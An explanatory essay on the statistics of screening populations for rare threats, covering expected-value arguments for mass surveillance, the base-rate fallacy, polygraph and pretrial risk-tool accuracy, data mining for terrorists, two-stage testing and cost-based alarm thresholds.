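# Screening for rare threats: base rates, false alarms and expected-value arguments

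## The argument for monitoring everyone and the numbers it depends on

Screening for a rare threat means checking a large group of people, nearly all of them harmless, to find the few who intend serious harm. The US Department of Energy gives polygraph (lie-detector) tests to laboratory staff to look for spies, and European states search airline passenger records for terrorists. In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a more ambitious plan, Total Information Awareness, a US programme to gather as much data as possible about everyone and search it for signs of a plot. Congress ended its funding in September 2003. In *Wire Trap*, published in The New Republic in early 2006, the judge Richard Posner imagined a similar system in which computers would scan all electronic communications and intelligence officers would read whatever the computers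 flagged.

### The argument in five premises

Defenders of such programmes usually appeal to expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

1. A successful attack would cause a loss L.
2. Without monitoring, the probability of such an attack in a given year is p.
3. Monitoring everyone would remove a fraction r of that risk.
4. The expected saving, p × r × L, is greater than C, the yearly cost of the monitoring.
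5. A government should adopt any measure whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.

If all five hold, the government should monitor everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that monitoring removes a fifth of that risk. The expected saving is then $200 million a year, and any programme that costs less passes the test. Because the calculation multiplies the probability by the loss, someone who thinks an attack is ten times less likely but ten times worse gets the same $200 million.

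The Becker-Posner Blog (2010), which Posner wrote with the economist Gary Becker, gave the rule in its simplest form after a failed attempt to bomb an airliner at Christmas. If an event would cost $x and has a probability of .01, one should spend up to $.01x to prevent it. This version assumes that r is 1, meaning that the precaution removes the whole risk. The post then raises the harder question of how much likelier a successful attack would become if airports dropped the precautions they had just introduced. That increase is p × r, and nobody can work it out from the size of the disaster.

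People who accept this form of reasoning can still disagree about surveillance. Charles Hooper, writing for the economics website Econlib, defined the benefit of spying by the National Security Agency (NSA) as the reduction in the probability of attack times the damage averted. He concluded that the costs were substantially higher and that the NSA should stop spying on Americans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers much larger losses. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he supposes that a future invention might let one person destroy a city, and describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. At $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He thinks protection against such an invention is a considerable reason to build the capacity to watch everyone, and that the strength of this reason is roughly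 proportional to the probability that the danger is real. He doesn't say whether it outweighs the reasons against building that capacity.

Two of the quantities, r and C, depend on how well the alarms separate dangerous people from harmless ones. Monitoring stops an attack only if the screen flags the attacker and investigators then pick that person out from everyone else on the list and prevent the attack. Hooper, in Econlib's *NSA Surveillance*, assumes that finding a terrorist gives the government only a 20% chance of preventing an attack, because many terrorists never act and the government has a poor record of preventing specific crimes. On that assumption, a screen that flags nine attackers in ten removes at most 18% of the risk, even if investigators identify every attacker it flags. Deterrence can also raise r, and it does not require correct alarms. The National Research Council's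 *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by an American scientific advisory body, concluded that polygraph tests may well deter some wrongdoing because people believe in them, whatever their real accuracy.

As for C, Posner argued that a computer search does not invade privacy, because a program is not a sentient being. If he is right, almost all the loss of privacy falls on the people whose messages an officer goes on to read, and its size depends largely on the number of false alarms. Hooper counts a huge loss of privacy for Americans in general, whether or not an alarm ever goes off, and false alarms increase C on his view too.

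### What an alarm means

The base rate is the share of the screened population in which the threat is present. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless people that it flags. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who are real threats. An investigator with a list of flagged people needs the PPV, but tests of the equipment measure only the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

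Suppose a government monitors 10 million people, 10 of whom are planning an attack. If the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 9 of the 10 planners and about 10,000 harmless people.

| | Planning an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,990 | 9,989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

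The PPV is 9 divided by 10,009, or about 0.09%, so roughly one flagged person in 1,100 is planning an attack. The alarm is still informative, because it multiplies the probability that a person is planning an attack by about 900. This factor is the likelihood ratio, the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. But the probability was only one in a million before the alarm, so it is still less than one in a thousand afterward.

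The screen also classifies 99.9% of the population correctly. A screen that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9999% correctly, but it would miss all ten planners.

Bayes' rule turns the same count into a formula. Write b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. In a population of N people there are N × b threats, of whom the screen flags N × b × s. There are N × (1 − b) harmless people, of whom it flags N × (1 − b) × f. Divide the flagged threats by everyone flagged, and N cancels:

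PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, b is 0.000001, s is 0.9 and f is 0.001. The numerator is 0.0000009 and the denominator is about 0.001001, which gives a PPV of 0.0009, or 0.09%, as before. The formula does not include N, so a town and a continent with the same share of planners have the same PPV, although the continent has many more false alarms to investigate.

The formula applies equally well to diseases, spies and computer intrusions. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, from the Austrian digital-rights group epicenter.works, uses the example of a city of a million people with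 100 terrorists and a surveillance system with the same 99% accuracy. The base rate is also one in 10,000, so a person the system flags has about a 1% chance of being a terrorist. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* uses a disease ten times as common and a test that never misses a case, which raises the chance that a positive result is correct to about 9%.

The National Research Council did this calculation for the polygraph, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included 10 spies and a test that would catch 8 of them. Some 1,606 people would fail, of whom about 1 in 200 would be a spy. The base rate in that example is a thousand times higher than among the 10 million, but the PPV is only about five times higher because the test wrongly fails 16% of loyal staff. The council also thought the research did not support the level of accuracy it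 had assumed.

### The base-rate fallacy

The screen's 99.9% accuracy is the probability that it will pass a harmless person. In the example above, a person it flags has only a 0.09% chance of being guilty. Someone who hears that a 99.9% accurate system has flagged a man may still conclude that he is 99.9% likely to be guilty. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the threat is.

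The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel studied it with a puzzle that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had devised. In a city with two cab companies, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. In a court test under similar light, the witness names each colour correctly about 80% of the time. What are the chances that the cab was Green?

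Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness would call 12 of those Green. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 Blue cabs Green, so 12 of 29 "Green" reports are correct, or 41%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports the answers of 52 people. The median answer was 80%, and 36% of them gave exactly that figure, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Only about one in ten were close to 41%. Bar-Hillel's subjects were mostly applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who were given the problems during their entrance exams and had good reason to try hard.

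Another version of the puzzle suggests why they went wrong. Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a pedestrian who had not seen the cab's colour but had heard an intercom inside it, and told 35 people that 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have intercoms. The arithmetic is identical, yet the median answer fell to 48%. Bar-Hillel argues that people can use base rates, but set them aside as irrelevant when they also have evidence that seems to be about the particular case. A witness's report about this cab is evidence of that kind, and an alarm that names a person presumably is too.

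Even worthless evidence can lead people to ignore base rates. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, asked people to judge from short character sketches whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. They told one group that 30 of the 100 men were engineers, and the other that 70 were. Without a sketch, the groups correctly put the chance that a man was an engineer at 30% and 70%. Given a sketch written to reveal nothing about the man's profession, both groups gave a median answer of 50%.

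Psychologists disagree about how deep-seated the error is. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when the problem is stated in frequencies instead of probabilities, a claim Collins examines in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. If he is right, that is a good reason to tell an official "9 out of 10,009" before mentioning any percentage. But an official who hears only that the system is 99.9% accurate would be no less likely to make the error.

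One legitimate reason for quoting accuracy in that way is that, as Bar-Hillel points out, the rates at which a test correctly identifies threats and non-threats stay the same when it moves to a new population, while the share of its alarms that are correct (the PPV) changes. A supplier can therefore state a false-positive rate once, but someone must recalculate the PPV for every group the customer decides to screen. Lawyers recognised the consequences well before mass data collection. Bar-Hillel cites Alan Dershowitz and others, who argued in the 1970s that because violence is rare, a person whom the authorities detain as potentially dangerous is probably harmless.

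### Per person, per message and per year

A base rate depends on what is being counted, and arguments about surveillance often change what they count partway through. Schneier's essays show how much this changes the result. In 2006 he assumed a system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent items and misses one real threat in a thousand. He applied it to a trillion events a year, such as emails, phone calls and purchases, ten of which belonged to terrorist plots, and got a billion false alarms for every real plot. A year later, in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, Schneier (2007) kept the error rates but counted a billion possible "plots", one of them real, and got 10 million false alarms for that plot. The result changes again if people are counted. His trillion events came from ten per American per day, which implies about 275 million Americans. If ten of them are plotters, the same 1% rate gives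 about 275,000 false alarms per plotter. All three figures are discouraging, but the largest is more than 3,000 times the smallest.

Readers of the 2006 essay noticed a related problem. Schneier had contrasted terrorism with credit-card fraud, where data mining works well, by pointing out that thieves misuse about 1% of cards each year. That rate is per card, while his rate for terrorism was per event. One reader objected that a fair comparison would count card transactions. Schneier told another critic that he had tried counting people instead of cards in his drafts and that it made little difference. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the objection about transactions. His stronger argument, that a false alarm about a credit card takes only one phone call to resolve, doesn't depend on the comparison.

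The same choice arises in computer security. Axelsson describes a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000 per record. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would then be genuine. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead uses the proportion of hackers among the users as the base rate. If one of Axelsson's two dozen users were behind both intrusions, that proportion would be about 4%, some 2,000 times the rate per record.

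False-positive rates also have units, such as per person or per message. A rate of 0.1% per person means the screen wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand. At 0.1% per message, a harmless person who sends 50 messages a day sets off a false alarm every 20 days on average, or about 18 a year. Across 10 million such people, that is half a million false alarms a day.

The p in the second premise is a different quantity, the probability per year that an attack happens. Relating it to the number of people planning an attack takes further assumptions. If each of the 10 planners independently has a 2% chance of attempting an attack this year, and half of all attempts succeed, as Hooper assumes, the probability of at least one successful attack is just under 10%. The base rate per person is still one in a million. Using 10% as the base rate in the PPV formula would wrongly give 99%, making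 nearly every alarm look genuine. Using one in a million as p in the second premise would make an attack with an almost one-in-ten chance of happening this year look like one to expect once in a million years.

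## Why most alarms are false when the threat is rare

### Odds before and after a flag

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds than with percentages. The odds that a person is a threat are the number of threats divided by the number of harmless people, so 10 planners in a population of 10 million give odds of 1 to 999,999. Dividing the number of threats that the screen flags, N × b × s, by the number of harmless people it flags, N × (1 − b) × f, gives the odds that a flagged person is a threat:

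odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × s / f

Here b / (1 − b) is the prior odds (the odds before the alarm), and s / f is the likelihood ratio. In the example, 1/999,999 × 900 is about 1 to 1,111, or 9 planners to 10,000 harmless people.

For half of all alarms to be right, the odds after a flag must be 1 to 1. That would take a likelihood ratio of about a million, more than a thousand times the screen's current 900. Catching all ten planners instead of nine would raise the ratio only to 1,000. Nearly all the improvement would have to come from lowering the false-positive rate from one harmless person in 1,000 to about one in 1.1 million, or nine false alarms in the whole population.

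If a test's error rates stay the same when it moves to a new population, its likelihood ratio in one group predicts its PPV in another. We can check this with results from a medical competition described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), which compared software from 11 teams for detecting early cancerous growths in images of the oesophagus. The full test set had 3,232 images with growths and 23,176 without, or about 1 to 7. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the growths, 32% of the winning program's flags were right, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. The organisers expect only one growth per 100 normal images in routine check-ups, and at those odds a ratio of 3.4 predicts a PPV of 3.3%. When they resampled the test images to match those odds, the median PPV was 3.5%.

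### The polygraph at two thresholds

Many screens give each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. A stricter threshold usually raises the likelihood ratio, but the screen then misses more threats. The National Research Council worked out its polygraph example, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, at two thresholds.

| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
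| **Threshold set to catch most spies** | | | |
| Fail the test | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass the test | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| **Threshold set to limit false alarms** | | | |
| Fail the test | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Pass the test | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

The likelihood ratio is 5 at the first threshold and about 51 at the second, stricter one, so a failed test becomes about ten times stronger as evidence of spying. The PPV rises from 0.5% to almost 5%, but eight of the ten spies now pass, and 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. With a base rate of one in 1,000, the ratio would have to reach 999 for half the people who fail to be spies.

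The National Research Council then applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, 5,000 of whom are guilty. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the odds of guilt after a failed test equal the likelihood ratio. At the first threshold, 83% of those who fail are guilty, and at the second, 98%. The same polygraph could therefore be useful to a detective and useless to a laboratory director. After varying accuracy, threshold and base rate, the council concluded that the base rate had by far the largest effect on the number of false alarms per spy caught.

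In practice, American agencies seem to have chosen something like the stricter setting. The council cites 8,784 counterintelligence tests by the Department of Defense, in which only 3% of people gave significant responses or substantive information. It infers that most serious spies would pass such a test. Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI for years, would probably have passed three such tests in 15 years without trying to beat them. The council worried that officials would treat people who passed as cleared.

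### Predicting violent re-arrest

Courts in the United States use risk-assessment tools on more than a million defendants a year, and the scores influence whom they hold in jail before trial. In most places, police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony while they await trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, asks how informative a "high risk" label must be at such base rates. Solving the odds formula for the likelihood ratio shows that a tool with a PPV of at least v needs

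likelihood ratio ≥ v / (1 − v) × (1 − b) / b

This is Bayes' rule rearranged, so it applies to a neural network, a points system or a judge's intuition alike. Pollanen tabulates the ratio that a tool would need:

| Base rate | PPV of 25% | PPV of 50% | PPV of 75% | PPV of 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 891 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 147 | 441 |
| 3% | 11 | 32 | 97 | 291 |
| 5% | 6 | 19 | 57 | 171 |
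| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

At a 3% base rate, a tool must flag true cases about 32 times as often as other people for half its "high risk" labels to be right. Pollanen puts this ratio at 2 to 6 for current tools. The most direct evidence comes from 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, scored by a tool called COMPAS. It flagged 39.6% of those later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3. Because 17.3% of the group were re-arrested for violence, 47% of the flags were right. With the same ratio and a 3% base rate, only 12% would be right.

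For other tools the evidence is less direct. Their evaluators usually publish the AUC, which is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A tool that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. A review of 19 tools found a median of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and Pollanen infers from an AUC of about 0.70 that the ratio is below 5 at the thresholds courts use. A stricter threshold could raise the ratio, as it did for the polygraph. But Pollanen argues that a tool with an AUC of about 0.65 would need a threshold so extreme that it would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones.

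Correcting the scores doesn't help either. Suppose a tool gives a group of defendants a 40% chance of violence, but police later arrest only 12% of them. A statistician can rescale the scores so that the tool reports a more accurate 12% for this group. But rescaling keeps the defendants in the same order, so if the threshold is rescaled too, the tool flags the same people, with the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and likelihood ratio. To raise the ratio, the tool has to rank people differently, which requires new information or better use of the existing information.

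Judges may already have jailed the most dangerous defendants, in which case arrest rates among those they release understate the true base rate. Pollanen considers this the best objection to the argument. But even at a base rate of 6%, the required ratio would be about 16, still well above what the tools achieve.

Pollanen also argues that heavy policing makes the tools less informative, because many of them count entries on a person's record, such as earlier arrests. The paper compares two invented groups with the same 3% base rate, whose violent members have identical records. Police watch one group more closely, so a nonviolent member has a 35% chance of showing each of ten risk markers, against 15% in the other group. The same tool then has a likelihood ratio of 57 and a PPV of 64% in the less-policed group, but a ratio of 4.2 and a PPV of 11% in the more-policed one. In the Broward County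 data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average but 2.9 times the false-positive rate. That fits the model, although it doesn't show that policing was the cause. The bound also doesn't rule out accurate prediction of rare violence, since a tool with a likelihood ratio of 57, if one could be built, would clear it.

### Matching any 15 of 1,000 attributes

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) explains why it is harder than it seems for a system that holds thousands of facts about each person to reach a very high ratio by requiring many coincidences at once. Suppose a system checks 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, such as having been at a place where a crime occurred, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. If investigators name 15 attributes in advance, the chance that an innocent person matches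 all of them is 0.005 to the power of 15, or about 3 in 10^35, so we would expect nobody on Earth to match by accident.

But a system that searches for unknown plots has no such list, so it may flag anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes. There are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose those 15. An innocent person matches five attributes on average, and the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. Under that distribution, each innocent person has a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15 matches, which means about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

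Even if every real planner matched at least 15 attributes, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.000226, or about 4,400. With one planner in the city, one alert in 227 would be correct.

The figure of 226 per million rests on the assumption that a person's attributes are independent of one another. They often aren't, since someone who regularly visits one flagged street probably passes through the next one too. If the attributes came in 500 pairs that always matched together, innocent people would still match five on average, but more than 4,000 per million would reach the threshold. Pollanen also assumes that different people's matches are independent, and says that false alerts would only increase if they were not. This is doubtful, because the average stays at 226 per million however people's matches are related, as long as each person's own chance remains 0.0226%. Dependence between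 people would instead make false alerts arrive in bunches, for example when a football game brings thousands of people to a flagged area.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Under the same assumptions, requiring 20 matches instead of 15 would leave fewer than one false alert per million people. The paper models only innocent people, so it doesn't show how many planners that threshold would miss. Its more worrying result is that a system can fail abruptly as the data grow. If the agency doubles the number of attributes to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, an innocent person matches ten on average, and more than 80,000 people per million set off an alert.

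### Schneier's case against data mining

In 2000 the computer-security researcher Axelsson calculated that an intrusion detector in a small office would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 log records for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even if it caught every intrusion. He also cited studies of power-station and paper-mill operators, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

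Six years later Schneier made the argument about terrorism. He thinks data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of data, works best when the searchers have a well-defined profile, attacks are reasonably frequent and false alarms do little harm. Credit-card fraud meets these conditions. Terrorist plots are rare and differ from one another, so nobody can write a good profile of the next one. The hypothetical system in his essay has a likelihood ratio of about 100, and only one event in 100 billion belongs to a plot. Police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day to find about one real plot a month. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million, which Schneier calls absurd, would still leave 2,750 false alarms a day, and the system would miss more of the real plots. He would rather have people investigate and use computers to help them.

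The published replies accept the arithmetic but not the conclusion. One argument is that an alarm only opens an inquiry. The data-mining specialist Ted Senator wrote in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009) that a human analyst normally studies a match more closely, and that nobody should take serious action on a match alone. The National Research Council gave the same advice about failed polygraph tests. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) wrote that 3 million false positives would be a problem, but a system with 30,000 might be useful.

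A screen with a low PPV can still be useful. In the example of 10 million people, it produces a list of about 10,000 that includes nine of the ten planners. Whether the list is worth having depends on what each inquiry costs and whether the inquiry can recognise a planner. The National Research Council understood that when Department of Energy staff failed a polygraph test, further investigation almost always cleared them unless they had confessed. That is to be expected when spies are so rare, but it doesn't show whether the investigators would have recognised one.

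Another reply is that a screen can rank people instead of sorting them into suspects and non-suspects. A 2010 post on the data-mining blog Abbott Analytics, which also appeared on SmartData Collective as *Data Mining and Terrorism… Counterpoint*, points out that many systems produce probabilities. Their users rank people by probability and start at the top, as a marketing firm does with its most likely customers, and the list can be useful without being perfect. Ranking lets an agency match its workload to its staff, but starting at the top has the same effect as setting a strict threshold, and the polygraph example shows how many spies a strict threshold can miss. The post also concedes that it would be naive to expect computers to identify previously unknown terrorists with any serious reliability.

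The defenders' best point is that an agency can raise the base rate among the people it screens by starting with known suspects and examining the people they call, pay or travel with. Suppose one in 1,000 of these contacts is planning an attack. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 900 then has a PPV of about 47%, compared with 0.09% in the general population. Several of Schneier's readers made this point in 2006. Another replied that Schneier was objecting to data mining as the starting point of an investigation, which is different from following up evidence against particular people.

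Senator agrees with critics that predictive data mining is unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening a whole population, at least with the methods of 2009, and says that following connections from known suspects matters more than matching patterns. But he disagrees with critics who assume that a system decides in a single stage. He argues that no serious designer would build one that way, because everyone in the field knows it wouldn't work.

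### Screening twice

If the 10,009 people whom the screen flagged take a second test with the same 90% sensitivity and 0.1% false-positive rate, it flags about 8 of the 9 planners and 10 of the 10,000 harmless people. The PPV rises from 0.09% to about 45%. Each test multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a planner by 900, so the two together multiply them by 810,000, which is close to the million needed for even odds.

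Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose some harmless people set off the first alarm for a reason that will also set off the second. A journalist who covers terrorism, for example, might call suspects and also read their websites. The next table shows the results when different shares of the 10,000 false alarms have such a cause. In every row, the second test flags 8.1 planners on average.

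| Share of false alarms that the second test is bound to repeat | Harmless people flagged twice | PPV after both tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10 | 45% |
| 1% | 110 | 7% |
| 10% | 1,009 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5,005 | 0.16% |

An overlap of just 1% removes most of the gain, because the second test's likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the overlap. With a 10% overlap it is at most 10, however accurate the test is on everyone else. Repeating the same kind of test is therefore a poor way to confirm an alarm. The National Research Council notes that anxiety about being tested can produce the bodily responses that polygraph examiners take for signs of lying, so an anxious employee who fails once may well fail again. A useful second test would draw on different evidence, as a biopsy does after a mammogram. The council found no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as that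 second test in security screening.

Each stage also misses some real threats. In the example, a planner has a 90% chance of being flagged at each stage, so the two tests together catch 81% of planners. The usual remedy in medicine is to make the first test very sensitive and use the second to remove the false alarms. The National Research Council points out that in screening for spies, a sensitive first test sends many more loyal people on to a detailed and expensive investigation. If the tests are independent, their order doesn't change who fails both, but it does affect the cost, because only the first test has to cover everyone.

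Senator combines two-stage testing with a higher base rate. His example has 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are threats. A single test that is 99.9% accurate would flag about 100 harmless people for every threat. He then assumes two independent tests, 99% and 99.9% accurate, and a high-risk group that makes up 5% of the population and whose members are ten times as likely to be threats. Testing only this group would flag about 1,020 threats and 150 harmless people, a PPV of 87%. This is far better than Schneier's calculation would suggest, but it relies on two very accurate tests whose errors are independent.

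The agency still misses about two-thirds of the threats, because they are outside the high-risk group. Senator isn't troubled by this, since he is looking for groups, and one flagged member can lead investigators to the rest. If each member independently has a 34% chance of being flagged, the agency will flag at least one member of a six-person cell 92% of the time, but someone acting alone only 34% of the time. Senator calls the capable lone attacker the most serious objection to such systems, and thinks controls on dangerous materials would do more to stop that person. Lone attackers matter a great deal to the argument for monitoring everyone, because Bostrom's hypothetical danger is an invention that would let one person destroy a city.

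## How the costs of errors set the alarm threshold

In the example of 10 million people, the screen flags 10,009, of whom nine are planning an attack. Whether an agency should investigate everyone flagged depends on how much a successful inquiry saves and how much a wasted one costs.

### The threshold formula

Let q be the probability that an alarm is real. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a real alarm, compared with ignoring it, and let C be the cost of acting on a false one. Acting brings B with probability q and costs C with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is q × B − (1 − q) × C. That is above zero when

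q > C / (B + C)

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the medical threshold to Pauker and Kassirer, who set it at 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy person. With C in place of H, the two formulas are identical.

Suppose that a successful attack would cost $1 billion, each planner has a 1% chance of carrying one out this year, and an inquiry always stops a planner. Acting on a true alarm then averts an expected loss of $10 million. If each false alarm costs $5,000, including the investigator's time and the harm to the person investigated, the threshold is 5,000 / 10,005,000, or about 0.05%. The list's PPV of 0.09% exceeds this threshold. The nine true alarms save an expected $90 million, while the 10,000 false ones cost $50 million.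 Costs and benefits are equal at $9,000 per false alarm. At $15,000, the threshold rises to 0.15%, the false alarms cost $150 million, and the agency should ignore the list.

Screening can therefore be worthwhile even when PPV is low, but a huge possible loss doesn't justify it until someone has estimated C. B also has to account for inquiries that fail. If investigators stopped only one in five of the planners they looked into, B would fall to $2 million and the threshold would rise to 0.25%, which this list would not meet even at $5,000 per false alarm.

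The formula does not specify how to compare the two kinds of harm. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction, describes their ratio as typically subjective and varying from one clinician or patient to another. Djulbegovic and colleagues add an explicit weight for patients who mind the harms of treatment more than those of the disease. A government that gave the costs of false alarms three times their normal weight would count $5,000 as $15,000, and so reach the opposite decision about the list from the same facts.

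### Setting the threshold on a score

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the Second World War, applies the same reasoning to screens that give each person a score. Planners tend to score higher than harmless people, but the two groups' scores overlap, so any threshold produces both missed threats and false alarms.

An agency should flag a person when the odds that this person is a threat exceed C/B. By Bayes' rule, that happens when the likelihood ratio of the person's score is greater than

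(C / B) × (1 − b) / b

Here the likelihood ratio of a single score is how many times more likely a planner is to receive that score than a harmless person is. In the example, the minimum ratio for raising an alarm is about 500 when a false alarm costs $5,000, and 1,500 when it costs $15,000.

Considering individual scores can change the decision about the list. Suppose the 1,000 highest scorers include seven of the planners, and the other 9,009 people include two. At $5,000 per false alarm, investigating the top group yields a net benefit of $65 million, while investigating the rest loses $25 million. The full list passes the test on average, but the agency would do better to investigate only the top group. Even at $15,000 per false alarm, when the full list fails, investigating the top group yields a net benefit of about $55 million.

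The gain from a well-chosen threshold depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are. The usual measure is d′ (d-prime), the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, list published values of 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 2.0 for a prostate-cancer test and between 1.5 and 2.7 for polygraphs. Values of 3 or more are rare. If scores follow a normal distribution, a screen with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate needs a d′ of about 4.4, well above any value they list.

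With a d′ of 2 and false alarms costing $5,000 each, the best threshold would flag about 200 harmless people and less than 2% of planners. The expected net benefit would be about $750,000, compared with $40 million for the more accurate screen. A programme can have a positive expected net benefit even if it almost never finds a planner, and $750,000 may not cover the cost of running it.

Scurich and colleagues wrote their report, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, to help the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) choose which air passengers should get quicker checks. They had no data from which to estimate d′ for the agency's risk scores, and they call the trade-off between errors an inherently subjective value judgement. They learned that the TSA selects passengers partly at random, rather than by a fixed threshold, so that an attacker can't count on a quick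 check. In their hypothetical calculations with a d′ of 2, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubled the expected cost of errors, from 0.16 to 0.30 per passenger, where 1 is the cost of a single error. Those calculations assume that half of passengers are low-risk and that both errors cost the same, so we can't tell from them whether the deterrence justifies the extra errors at a real airport.

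### When the possible loss has no limit

As B grows and C stays the same, C / (B + C) approaches zero. In the example, the 9,989,991 people who pass the screen include one planner, so each has about a one in 10 million chance of being a threat. At $5,000 per false alarm, the threshold falls below that probability once B exceeds about $50 billion. The agency should then investigate everyone, so it no longer needs the screen. If B can grow without limit, evidence of innocence can spare someone an investigation only if it reduces their probability of being a threat to exactly zero.

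This conclusion holds only if C stays at $5,000 as the number of inquiries rises from 10,000 to 10 million. If an investigator can complete 25 inquiries a year, the agency would need 400,000 investigators. Recruiting that many would presumably raise the cost of each inquiry and lower its quality. Investigating a whole population also does harm that may not be counted when the harms to each person are added up.

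### The blank table in the polygraph report

An appendix to the National Research Council's polygraph report includes a blank table for weighing these costs in practice. The table lists five policies: no screening, a cheap interrogation without a polygraph, some polygraph testing, much polygraph testing, and an expensive screen without the polygraph. For each policy, an analyst would enter the number of people screened, the cost, the number of spies remaining, and the numbers of false accusations and security violations.

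To estimate the base rate, an analyst could start with the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, then add guesses for the spies whom agencies caught but kept secret and those who were never caught. The analyst would divide the total by the number of people with access to critical information. Estimating accuracy requires records of past performance, but the National Research Council found that agencies do not collect screening data in a form that allows this. The programme's total cost is easier to calculate than what the polygraph adds to an interrogation without one.

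The council considered the expected cost of an undetected spy the hardest figure to estimate, because the cost of a single spy ranges from almost nothing to enormous amounts. Many of the 139 were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets. Of the spies caught since 1978, 38% were on their first attempt.

The cost of a false alarm varies too. When an applicant fails the test, they have to look for another job, and the agency usually finds another candidate. When an established employee fails, the agency may have to train a replacement and may damage colleagues' morale, while the employee may be left with skills that no other job uses. C is therefore much higher for employees, so the agency should set a higher threshold for acting on their results, other things being equal.

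Despite the empty table, the council concluded that the polygraph gives the Department of Energy an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. In its hypothetical counts, switching from the strict threshold to the looser one that catches most spies would catch six more spies but fail 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 per additional spy. If each false accusation costs $50,000, someone who prefers the looser threshold has to believe that catching a spy is worth more than about $13 million. That is plausible for a spy like Robert Hanssen, but not for a clerk with little to sell.

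### A fixed number of investigators

The threshold formula treats each alarm separately, as though an agency could always hire another investigator. Suppose instead that the agency has 100 investigators, who together can complete 2,500 inquiries a year, and that they pick names from the list at random. The next table compares the original list with a list of the 1,000 highest scorers and with the list produced by a much looser threshold that catches every planner.

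| Alarm threshold | People flagged | Planners flagged | Planners investigated, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 1,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Original | 10,009 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Loose | 100,010 | 10 | 0.25 |

The loose threshold has perfect sensitivity, but investigators reach only a ninth as many planners as they do with the original threshold, because each false alarm they pursue takes time they could have spent on a planner. The extra names would do less harm if investigators started with the highest scores. But once all investigators are busy, a new alarm deserves an inquiry only if it is more likely to be real than the one it displaces, even if its probability of being real exceeds C / (B + C).

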